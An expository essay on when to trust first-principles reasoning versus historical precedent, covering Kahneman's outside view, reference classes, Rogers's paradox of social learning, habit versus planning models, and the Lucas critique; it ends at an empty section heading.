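# When to reason from first principles and when to rely on historical precedent

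## The two ways of reaching a judgement and what each costs

People judge what will happen, or what to do, in two broad ways. First-principles reasoning means working out what must follow from general laws, causes or incentives, without relying on how similar cases turned out. Reasoning from precedent means using past cases as evidence of what will happen or what works. Precedent in this sense is only evidence, unlike a court's precedent, which can bind later courts. Most people mix the two, and since the 1970s psychologists and forecasters have studied when each deserves trust.

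Much of that work goes back to an episode in Israel. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had persuaded officials at the Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgement and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the textbook. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, had written down about two years. Kahneman then asked him how other teams that started from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly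 below average.

The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman had left the country by then, the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky drew a now-standard distinction from this. The team's first estimates took the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which means forecasting from a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster groups with the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, which for failure was 40%. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had described the same two approaches as "internal" and "external" in *Intuitive Prediction*, years before the team finished its book.

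A base rate is a starting point. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when all one knows is that she lives in New York. The best guess is the average for women in the city, and one adjusts it upward on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. In the textbook story, Fox's survey was informal and came from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method.

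### What first-principles reasoning costs

The obvious drawback of reasoning from first principles is the effort it takes. Elon Musk is probably its best-known advocate, but even he said in a 2013 interview with the American Physical Society, *Entrepreneur Elon Musk Talks About his Background in Physics*, that applying it to everyday life "would just require too much mental energy". He thinks people have to run most of their lives by analogy, or by copying others with small variations, and he would keep first principles for breaking new ground.

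Musk's stock example, in *Elon Musk: First Principles*, is the battery pack. People said that packs would always be expensive because they always had been. Musk listed what goes into a battery (cobalt, nickel, aluminium, carbon, some polymers, a steel can), looked at what those materials would cost on a metals exchange, and arrived at about $80 per kilowatt-hour. The sum takes minutes for someone who already knows what a cell contains, but acquiring that knowledge takes much more effort. The result is only a rough minimum price at current material costs, and it leaves out how long anyone will need to find a cheap way of turning the materials into cells.

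Such omissions are the second drawback, and they are harder to allow for than effort. Kahneman attributes his team's delay to divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies, none of which the members could have foreseen individually. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the general point with a building that is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather stays good. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Planners who know this and add some slack usually add too little, because they stay close to their original estimate. A base rate avoids this problem, though rather crudely, because the completion times of Fox's teams already included delays caused by divorce, whether or not anybody had thought of divorce as a cause.

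Causal arguments are also hard for other people to check. A sceptic could test Fox's 40% by finding the other teams and asking them. To test a forecast built up from causes, the sceptic needs to know the field nearly as well as the forecaster does, and has to notice what is missing from the argument as well as what is wrong in it.

A detailed forecast contains dozens of assumptions, and someone with an interest in the answer can adjust any of them. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, blames the bad forecasts for large transport projects partly on honest optimism and partly on "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding. He argues that if poor data and poor models were at fault, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, but they lean heavily in one direction and have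 not shrunk in decades. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view bypasses the problem because it relies directly on the outcomes of past projects. That seems too strong, since a promoter can also choose a flattering set of past cases, but the outside view leaves fewer choices to manipulate.

### What precedent costs

Fox needed only a few minutes to draw on precedent because he had spent a career among people who write curricula. A team without such an expert has to find the cases and learn how they ended, and failures tend to leave thinner records than successes.

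Sometimes there are hardly any comparable past cases. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky gave two examples, the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They thought a forecaster had little information about either beyond the particulars of the problem. They suggested a partial solution. The cost of developing a novel product may have no sensible reference class, but the percentage by which it will exceed its budget often does, because overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and this factor is common to very different projects.

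Past cases can also become outdated. If the ministry had changed how it approved textbooks since Fox's teams worked, seven to ten years would have been the wrong range, and studying the old completion times would not have revealed the error.

Precedents may also be copies of one another. If ten cities have the same policy because nine copied the first, they don't provide ten independent judgements that the policy is wise. Their outcomes may also be correlated, for example if they all hired the same consultants. When the outcomes of *n* cases have a correlation of *r* with one another, the cases carry as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With ten cases and a correlation of one half, that comes to 1.8. A forecaster who counts them as ten greatly overrates the evidence, and a long list of agreeing precedents doesn't show whether the cases are independent.

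Forecasts based on precedent are also poor at predicting extreme outcomes. Flyvbjerg concedes that they may miss an outcome that lies outside all the past cases. Kahneman and Tversky had already answered this objection by arguing that a fallible forecaster can have a chance of identifying a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. Their reply is fair where the two errors do about equal harm, but weaker where missing the one exception would be ruinous. They claim only that the bias towards extreme predictions is harmful "in most situations".

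Finally, people who have a good base rate often fail to use it. Some members of Kahneman's team knew the logic of forecasting professionally. In an earlier account of the story, from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, none of them disputed the relevance of Fox's figures, but they stopped mentioning them. In *The outside view*, Collins describes an experiment in which participants chose between a treatment and a control that worked half the time. When the treatment had a 90% success rate, 90% of participants chose it if they were given a story of a patient who did well, but only 39% did if the patient in the story did badly. With a story of a patient who did well, 78% chose a treatment that worked only 30% of the time.

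### The reference class problem

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long a psychology textbook will take to write. She could group it with all books, with all textbooks, or with psychology textbooks alone, and she would probably get a different estimate from each group. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Part of the difficulty is that a larger class gives a more precise failure rate but may include less similar projects. If 40% of the projects in a class failed, the standard error of that rate is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / *n*, where *n* is the number of independent cases. That is about 1.5 percentage points for a thousand books and about 15 points for ten psychology textbooks, so the underlying rate for the textbooks could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 70%. But most of the thousand books are novels, memoirs and the like, whose authors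 never had to satisfy a ministry. There is no similar formula for the error that comes from including them, because the forecaster would need to know how this book will turn out to measure how much it differs from the average.

Choosing the narrowest class that still has enough cases doesn't always work, because classes can overlap without nesting. The same project is a psychology textbook, a book by a committee, and the first book for a new school subject. Each description picks out a different set of past cases, and there may be no case that fits all three. For book sales, Kahneman and Tversky compared the classes of books by the same author, books on the same topic and books of the same general type. They thought the topic might serve best in that instance, but offered no general rule. Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for comparison, but this doesn't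 settle how to balance the two. Decades after the textbook, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman said there is no single answer. He advised trying several classes, taking some comfort if they agree, and thinking harder if they don't.

To choose a comparison, the forecaster has to ask what makes textbooks late. If the cause is slow committees, the forecaster should look at other books written by committees, or at other psychology texts if the cause is the difficulty of the subject. That is a judgement about causes, so even careful use of precedent involves some first-principles reasoning. First-principles reasoning also depends on precedent, since Musk's calculation uses chemistry and market prices that other people established by observation.

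### Trends are precedents too

Fox's evidence came from other teams, but a forecaster can also use a quantity's own history as precedent, either by assuming that the quantity will stay where it has been or by extending its past path, which is trend extrapolation. Jacob Steinhardt's lecture text *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* calls these zeroth-order and first-order approximations. Assuming no change often works very well. The United States deported 325,668 people in 2015 and 332,227 in 2016, and a similar guess for 2018 would have come close to the actual 337,287, even though there was a new president with very different rhetoric. The same method would have done worse for border apprehensions, which vary much more from year to year.

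The two readings of the record can contradict each other. In mid-February 2020, a forecaster could expect the world to look much the same at the end of March, or could expect Covid cases to keep climbing. Cases did keep climbing, and this changed nearly everything that people had assumed would stay the same. Steinhardt's other example is Tesla, whose revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, Tesla would make up more than half of the American economy by 2035, and in this case Steinhardt expected the economy to stay roughly as it is.

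Even "the trend continues" can mean several different forecasts. A straight line through Britain's case counts in late February 2020 rose by about 0.002 cases per million people each day. A straight line through the logarithm of the counts implies exponential growth, which fitted the following weeks much better. But a few hundred cases doubling every four and a half days would have infected everyone on earth within four months, which did not happen. A line through the number of free intensive-care beds would have shown almost nothing. It helps to know that infections cause more infections and that an epidemic runs into limits, but nobody could have learned about the limits from February's case counts.

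According to Kahneman, the textbook team knew how long their first two chapters had taken and assumed the rest would go at the same pace, though the more cautious members added a few months. The early chapters were easier than the others, and the team was probably at its most enthusiastic when writing them. So they extrapolated their two-year estimate from a very short and unrepresentative record. Nobody had worked through what it takes to get a new subject into a school system. The episode is good evidence that people neglect the record of others, but hardly any evidence about how well careful first-principles reasoning would have done. It also shows that "inside view" is a broader term than "first-principles reasoning", because a forecaster can consider only the details of a case without deriving anything from general causes.

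### What people mean by "outside view"

The outside view has since gained a good reputation, and people now use the term for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, complains that the term now does more harm than good. His list of things he had heard people call an outside view includes reference classes and trend extrapolation, but also averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, shifting an estimate by feel to correct for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" is just as mixed, with causal models, vivid imagining and deference to a few trusted people. One model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both lists. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

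Kokotajlo worries that untested methods gain credibility by sharing a name with a tested one. Somebody who says that an event is unlikely "on the outside view" may be relying on a dataset, or may just find the event weird. Kokotajlo would keep every method on the lists for the situations that suit it, but would name the specific method instead of using the terms "outside view" and "inside view".

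Some readers replied that most of the first list is still statistical reasoning from cases, and that the term needs only slight narrowing at most. A critical reviewer argued beneath Kokotajlo's post that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful concept, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter saw a real divide between the lists, because people using the outside methods look for patterns and treat them as evidence, while people using the inside methods look for mechanisms. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records that people also use the terms to distinguish one's private impression from the view one holds after allowing for everyone else's views.

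The distinction between patterns and mechanisms is real, and it is close to the one between precedent and first principles. But the first reply goes too far. Trends and base rates rest on outcomes that somebody can look up, while a sense that an idea is weird rests on no particular cases, and a survey of experts may only repeat their first-principles arguments. Evidence that reference classes work well therefore doesn't support relying on a sense of weirdness or a survey of experts, and Kokotajlo is right about that whatever one thinks of banning the words.

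Most decisions have some precedent available, and following it takes little effort. Reasoning from first principles takes more, and it may lead people to replace a wrong answer with a right one or to abandon a right answer. Whether it is worth the effort depends on how likely each of those outcomes is and how important the decision is.

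## Models of when copying pays and when working it out pays

Under a simple break-even rule, working a problem out is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by more than the effort required. The expected gain is the chance of correcting a bad precedent multiplied by the benefit of correcting it. The expected loss is the chance of wrongly overturning a good precedent multiplied by the harm of doing so.

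Suppose a company plans to copy a competitor's factory design, and choosing the wrong design would cost it $1,000,000. If it commissions an engineering study, there is a 10% chance that the design is wrong and the study corrects the mistake, and a 4% chance that the design is right and the study leads the company to reject it. On average the study is worth $100,000 − $40,000 = $60,000, so at a price of $50,000 the company should buy it. If the wrong design would cost only $500,000, the study would be worth $30,000, and the company should copy the design without it.

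Those percentages depend on both the precedent and the analyst. The 10% could come from a precedent that is wrong 20% of the time and an analyst who catches half of the errors. The 4% could come from the same analyst rejecting one in twenty of the good designs. If the precedent were wrong only 5% of the time, this analyst's study would correct a bad design in 2.5% of cases and overturn a good one in 4.75%. The company would then lose $22,500 on average by following the study, even if the study were free, and higher stakes would increase the loss. With these error rates, a free study helps only if the precedent is wrong more than about 9% of the time, and a $50,000 study only if it is wrong more than about 18% of the time.

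The company doesn't have to act on every disagreement. If it departs from precedent only when the study strongly favors doing so, it will make fewer corrections, but the number of wrong reversals may fall faster. The larger problem is that hardly anyone knows these error rates. Formal models of copying can't provide them, but they do show what makes a precedent more or less reliable.

### Rogers's model

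The break-even rule treats the reliability of precedent as given. But that reliability depends on what other people are doing, because nobody checks a practice that everyone copies. Rogers (1988), an anthropologist, studied this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* using an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves how to behave, and the others copy a random member of the previous generation. Rogers had in mind problems like a rat's choice of food. A rat that tries new foods will sometimes eat poison, while a rat that copies its elders is safer but misses out on new foods.

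In a simplified version of the model, the right behaviour is worth *b* and the wrong one is worth nothing. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but lose *c* in doing so, which leaves them with *b* − *c*. Copying involves no such loss. The environment changes between generations with probability *u*, and a change makes all the old behaviour worthless.

Let *p* be the share of the population that copies and *q* the probability that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. For that to happen, the environment must have stayed the same, which has probability 1 − *u*, and the individual copied must have been right. That individual either found out for itself (probability 1 − *p*), and was certainly right, or was another copier (probability *p*), and was right with probability *q*. So

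*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*],

which gives

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

When hardly anyone copies, *q* is close to 1 − *u*, and a copier earns about *b*(1 − *u*). This exceeds *b* − *c* only if *u* is less than *c*/*b*. When change is more frequent, copying is never better than working things out, because additional copiers only make copying less reliable.

If *u* = 0.1 and *c*/*b* = 0.3, a lone copier is right 90% of the time and gets an average net benefit of 0.9*b*, against 0.7*b* for individual learners, so copying spreads. Copiers' accuracy falls from 82% when half the population copies to 47% when 90% does. The two methods have the same average net benefit when copiers are right 70% of the time, which happens when about 74% of the population copies.

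At that point everyone earns 0.7*b*, exactly what they would earn if nobody copied. This happens because individual learners earn the same amount whatever the others do, and copying spreads until copiers earn no more than that. Biologists call this result Rogers's paradox, because it conflicts with the common belief that learning from others makes a group better off. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, think it is a paradox only in the sense that it violates many researchers' intuitions.

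A moderate amount of copying helps the group. In this example, the average payoff peaks at about 0.76*b*, when roughly half the population copies. But an individual learner can still gain by switching to copying at that point, and enough learners switch to eliminate the whole benefit. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) found the same tension in a different model, where individuals mix the two methods. Those individuals settled on more copying than was best for the group, though they still did better than pure individual learners.

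Slower change doesn't make Rogers's population any better off. If *u* fell to 0.05, about 88% would copy and everyone would still earn 0.7*b*. Easier investigation does raise earnings. If *c*/*b* fell to 0.15 and *u* stayed at 0.1, only 37% would copy and everyone would earn 0.85*b*.

The formula also shows how old copied information is. When 74% copy, the average copier relies on what an individual learner discovered nearly four generations earlier. When 99% copy, the average is a hundred generations. So someone who sees everybody following a practice should ask how many of them worked it out for themselves, and how recently.

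A good recent record for copying may only mean that nothing has changed lately. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates a version of Rogers's model with 10,000 agents, copiers do well until the environment changes, then all fail at once. If the environment never changes, copiers take over almost completely and the group does gain. Mathematics is such a case. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* points out that someone who was only taught the Pythagorean theorem gets the same correct answer as someone who has proved it.

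Rogers's individual learners are an imperfect stand-in for people who reason from first principles. They learn directly from the environment, as the rats do by tasting food, and they never get the wrong answer. Reasoning from general causes can go wrong, so the model probably makes such reasoning look more reliable than it is. But the point about copying holds for any way of finding out that takes effort or risk, since it depends only on some people taking on that effort or risk to get fresh information that others then use without doing the same.

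### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers listed several restrictions in his model. Successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be copied, and snerdwumps can't improve on what they copy or choose between copying and working things out according to how good the available information is. The best-known solution to the paradox relaxes the last of these. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed that individuals copy first and work the problem out only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

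In the simplified model, if everyone follows this strategy, everyone ends each generation with the right behaviour. A copied behaviour then fails only when the environment has just changed, so individuals lose *c* only in those generations and gain *b* − *uc* on average. With the same numbers as before, that is 0.97*b*, compared with 0.7*b* in Rogers's mixed population.

This assumes that checking doesn't reduce fitness. If a check reduces fitness by more than 0.07*b*, an individual does better by copying without checking and relying on everyone else's checks, so pure copiers start to return. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

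Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid and tested two strategies: copying first and working the problem out only if that fails, and the reverse. Both strategies could resolve the paradox, but under some conditions unthinking copying beat them both. When individuals copied only their neighbours, copying could spread while leaving the average individual worse off than one who never copied. A method's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it benefits the people who use it.

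Copying and then checking also depends on failures showing up while there is still time to do something else. They can with a recipe or software. But this approach would have been of little use to Kahneman's textbook team, who could have discovered that a two-year plan was wrong only after two years. When feedback is slow or a mistake is irreversible, people have to judge beforehand whether the precedent fits, which takes some reasoning about causes.

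### When there are many options

In *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that choose repeatedly among several options, whereas snerdwumps have two behaviours to choose from and learn once in their lives. One option gives a reward 90% of the time and the others less often. All agents learn from their own trials, and those with a heritable trait for copying also start life with reward estimates taken from a successful member of the previous generation. The best option changes between generations with probability *u*. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, each lasting until either every agent copied or none did.

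As in Rogers's model, frequent change suppressed copying. But having more options favoured it, and with enough options copying could take over even when the best option was more likely to change than to stay the same. This is partly because a good starting point saves more searching among ten options than between two. After a change, a copier with only two options starts out believing in the old best option and distrusting the new one. With ten options, the previous generation's experience contains less evidence against the new best option. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a separate simulation in which selection for copying was also stronger in more complex environments, although copying other agents' beliefs was sometimes harmful.

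Copying survived frequent change in Turner and colleagues' model because agents treated each inherited estimate as if it were a single observation of their own, so a few bad results could outweigh it. When agents stuck more rigidly to whatever looked best, copiers were slower to recover from outdated information. Turner and colleagues describe copying as a scaffold for individual learning, which is a better description than calling the two rival methods. An engineer who faces hundreds of possible designs and can test them cheaply should probably start from an existing design and be quick to abandon it. If there are only two choices and conditions have just changed, the old answer could be worse than no information.

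The model's assumptions help both kinds of learning. Agents lose nothing by experimenting except the payoffs they miss while doing so, and Turner and colleagues expect that adding a further penalty for each trial would favour copying even more. Copiers receive payoff estimates from the most successful of five elders. Real people often see what others do without seeing how well it works, which would probably make copying less valuable.

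### Choosing between habit and planning

People also copy their own past choices. A driver can rely on how the usual route has turned out before, or use a map to work out where each turn will lead. Neuroscientists have modelled how the brain might decide between the two.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, start from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever when no food comes. The rats press much less if they have had moderate training, but keep pressing much as before if they have had long training on this simple task. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the same shift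 from planning to habit in people.

The model can value an action in two ways, with a cached value or by planning. A cached value is a single number that summarises how much reward the action usually leads to, without any record of what the reward was. Planning works out the action's value by linking predictions about what each action will lead to. If the food has become disgusting, a rat that plans can tell at once that pressing the lever is pointless, but the cached value stays high until the rat has pressed the lever again and been disappointed.

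Daw and colleagues propose that the brain chooses between planning and habit by using whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation can change the value of every plan it affects, but each further step planned ahead adds some error. Habit avoids this error by looking up a stored value, but that value takes a lot of experience to learn accurately. The brain should therefore rely on planning early in training and on habit after long practice at a simple task. It should keep planning in complicated tasks, where it has less experience of each action, and for actions only a step away from the reward. The simulations reproduced this pattern, which broadly matches how rats behave, although the evidence about actions close to the reward is thinner.

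This goes against the common advice to fall back on precedent when unsure. An unfamiliar situation makes any forecast uncertain, but it may weaken precedent more, because there are few relevant cases to learn from. The rule is hard to use deliberately because people are bad at judging how uncertain they are. The private estimates of Kahneman's team were much closer together than Fox's figures for other teams, so anyone who trusted the narrower range would have chosen the wrong forecast.

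Even when planning is more accurate, it may not be worth the time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, compare the value of deliberating with the reward the animal could have earned in the meantime. The value of deliberating is how much the animal can expect its choice to improve if it learns exactly what an option is worth. The forgone reward is the average reward per unit of time, multiplied by the time deliberation takes.

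Deliberation can be worthwhile when the plausible values of the options overlap. Suppose someone values option A at 10 and option B at 8 from past experience, but B's true value could be 14 (with a probability of 25%) or 6 (75%). Learning B's true value changes the choice only if it is 14, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If the person earns 0.5 a minute on average, they should be willing to spend up to two minutes finding out. If B could not be worth more than 9, investigating it would be pointless, however uncertain its value.

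Keramati and colleagues' simulated animals stopped deliberating after about 100 rounds of training when one action was clearly better, but were still deliberating after 240 rounds when two actions were equally good. In Daw and colleagues' model, by contrast, the relative value of the options doesn't affect whether the animal deliberates.

Of these models, the one by Keramati and colleagues is closest to the break-even rule, but it leaves out the loss from wrongly overturning a good precedent. They assume for simplicity that planning gives perfect information, so planning can never replace a good habit with a bad choice. They also calculate the value of deliberating from the habit's own record, which doesn't reflect a change until results get worse. In their simulation of the spoiled food, the heavily trained animals began to deliberate again only after going unrewarded for a while. They acknowledge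 a similar problem when people are told about a change, since this improves their planning without affecting the record their habits are based on.

### The case for inherited practice

In these models, individuals who investigate can usually discover which behaviour is better. Defenders of tradition doubt that this holds for many customs. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". The economist Friedrich Hayek suggested in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that groups with better rules prosper and others imitate them, so the rules can reflect the trial and error of many people even if nobody can say what the rules are for.

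The anthropologist Joseph Henrich stresses that people, unlike other animals, rely on others for large and important parts of their behaviour. His best-known example, from his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. A cook who reasoned that the other steps were unnecessary could skip them, save hours of work, and notice nothing wrong for years, even though the cyanide was causing gradual harm.

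The cook would be wrong to conclude that a step has no purpose just because she can't think of one. In the break-even rule, this mistake raises the chance of wrongly overturning a good precedent. Copying first and checking afterwards doesn't protect her, because the shortened method passes every check she can make.

Treating maize with a caustic agent is a similar case. It makes more of the grain's nutrients available, but people did it long before anyone knew that. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, add that a cook who wrongly believes the treatment removes impurities might soak the kernels longer or rinse them more thoroughly, which could improve the result. So even a mistaken theory can help someone refine a custom, though it would be dangerous to abandon the custom on the basis of that theory.

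Deffner and McElreath give a more precise version of the argument for tradition. If a practice helps people survive, those who follow it are more likely to reach old age, so it can be more common among the old than among the young. In one of their examples, 93% of people with the right practice survive each period, against 85% of the rest, and there is a 1% chance per period that a change in the environment makes the practice useless. If nobody copies and half of the young find the right practice, their formula implies that about 64% of people who have lived another ten periods follow it, and about 70% after twenty. The share then declines because older people are more likely to have learned their practice before the last change. When Deffner and McElreath allowed copying in this example, about 98% of the population copied, compared with 38% in a version where the practice affected only fertility.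 The population with more copying ended up better adapted but took longer to recover when the environment changed.

Harmful customs survive too. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for many centuries. Bloodletting lasted partly because many patients recovered anyway, so slow and noisy feedback hid the harm, as it hides the danger of manioc. Foot-binding persisted because a family that gave it up alone could harm its daughter's chances of marriage, even if everyone would have been better off without the custom. Rogers warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, whose success depends on what others do.

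A custom's age is weaker evidence that it is useful if harmful customs often last too. If a useful custom has a 90% chance of surviving for a century and a harmful one has a 60% chance, then a century of survival raises the probability that a custom is useful only from 50% to 60%. The evidence for the Amazonian way of preparing manioc is much stronger, because we can compare it with what happened where people grew the plant without it. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the preparation method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

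## Models of when past patterns stop holding

In Rogers's model, every change in the environment makes the old behaviour useless. Real changes usually make only part of the historical record unreliable, and which part depends on what changed. A familiar cause can reach values nobody has seen before, a new cause can appear, or people can start to behave differently because the rules or the forecasts have changed.

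### What survives each kind of change

A bridge that has carried trucks of up to 20 tonnes will very probably carry one of 15. Its record is also decent evidence about a 21-tonne truck but poor evidence about a 40-tonne one, because steel stretches in proportion to the load only up to a limit, and the record doesn't show where that limit is. The heavier truck is a familiar kind of load, and only its size is new. The relationship between load and stretch still holds in the old range, and an engineer who knows how steel behaves can make some predictions about heavier loads.

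Large asteroids hit the Earth too rarely to leave a good record, but smaller ones have left many craters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) points out that scientists can in principle extrapolate from the smaller impacts to the larger ones and compare the result with craters elsewhere in the solar system.

When a new cause appears, the historical record remains valid for the old causes but leaves out the new one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below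 1 in 87,000. This estimate covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced, so it can't be applied to nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century. Old and new causes can also combine, for example if modern technology spreads a natural disease further than it would once have spread.

To estimate the risk from a new cause, a forecaster has to either work out how it would operate or find a wider reference class. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the second approach for cost overruns, using the record of other projects to forecast the cost of a novel product.

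People respond to forecasts, and their responses can make a forecast come true or prove it wrong. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts a traffic jam, drivers may take another road and prevent it. In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2011), Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues argue that such reactions limit the prediction of human behaviour in a way that natural scientists don't have to worry about. Past patterns continue to hold when they don't depend on what people expect, such as how long a factory takes to build. Habits may also persist for a while if people are slow to notice a change.

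### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas wrote the best-known analysis of this last problem. In the early 1970s, economists advised governments using large statistical models fitted mostly to postwar data. These models included the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. The models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

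Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that economic models estimated from past data could not predict the effects of a new policy, however well they fitted that data. Their equations summarise people's decisions, such as how much a firm produces. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy they have been living under. Once people understand a new policy, their expectations change, and so do their decisions. The old equations no longer describe those decisions, so an economist who uses them to predict the new policy's effects will get the wrong answer.

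In Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, a firm sees the price of its own product at once but has to guess the general level of prices. When its price rises more than expected, the firm can't tell whether demand for its product has grown, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are going up, which would not. It assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. For the whole economy, this gives

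output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, so firms expect 2%. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above trend, and in years with no inflation it is 1% below. An economist with thirty years of such data would find that higher inflation reliably came with higher output, and might advise the government to aim for 4% every year. This would raise output at first, but once firms expected 4%, output would be 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0% above trend, and the country would have more inflation with no gain in output.

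The value of *k* depends on policy too. It is proportional to *τ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of prices in individual markets around the general level, and *σ*² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the ratio is one half. If erratic policy then triples *σ*², the ratio drops to a quarter, because firms learn that a surprising price usually reflects inflation. A surprise of the same size then raises output only half as much as before.

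Lucas observed that the estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of the time, but not the unfavourable shift that followed. Keynesian economists questioned how much of the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment his critique explained, and looked for other causes. The critique's logic doesn't depend on who was right about the 1970s, though its practical importance partly does.

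The critique can also imply that a policy will have a larger effect than the record suggests. Governments sometimes give firms a tax credit for buying equipment. The standard estimates of its effect treated every credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy before it does. Lucas calculated that if a credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, introducing it would raise the amount of equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that a more realistic delay would make the figure somewhat smaller.

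Suppose that a bank has employed guards for fifty years and has never been robbed, because thieves expected to meet the guards. This record supports only the forecast that robberies will stay rare while the guards remain. An accountant who proposed to save the guards' wages because they had never stopped a thief would be misreading it. Secretly sending the guards home for one night wouldn't be a good test either, because thieves would not know they were gone. Similar banks that openly dismissed their guards would provide more useful evidence. Using that evidence is still reasoning from precedent, but from cases in which the policy itself changed.

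Lucas similarly thought that economists could hope to forecast the effects of a policy change if the new policy was a clear rule that everybody understood. They could do this by studying how behaviour had varied with the rules in the past. He saw no such hope for a series of unannounced decisions. He also thought that his critique seldom mattered for short-term forecasts, since forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent errors. One exception is a tax increase that the government announces as temporary, because people may immediately respond by cutting their spending much less than they would for a permanent one.

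Many economists responded by building structural models, which are based on quantities such as people's tastes and the available technology. They hoped these "deep" parameters would stay the same when policy changed. But deep parameters can also shift, and Lucas conceded in a footnote that technological change makes the relationship between inputs and output drift over time.

The way such models treat policy is also a problem. According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the strategy Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent recommended was open to Lucas's own criticism. Roughly, the strategy compares policy rules as if each would last forever once the government adopted it. But people who have just seen one rule replaced may expect the next to be replaced too, and act accordingly. The tax-credit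 calculation has this weakness, because its figure of 4.5 holds only if firms know the odds that the credit will come and go.

The critique is a good reason to distrust an old correlation after the rules change, but it doesn't show that any particular structural model will do better. A structural model needs extra assumptions about what people want and know, and if these are badly wrong, it may forecast worse than the correlation. Researchers have used data from laboratory experiments to test whether models based on economic theory transfer better to new settings.

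### Theories against analogies

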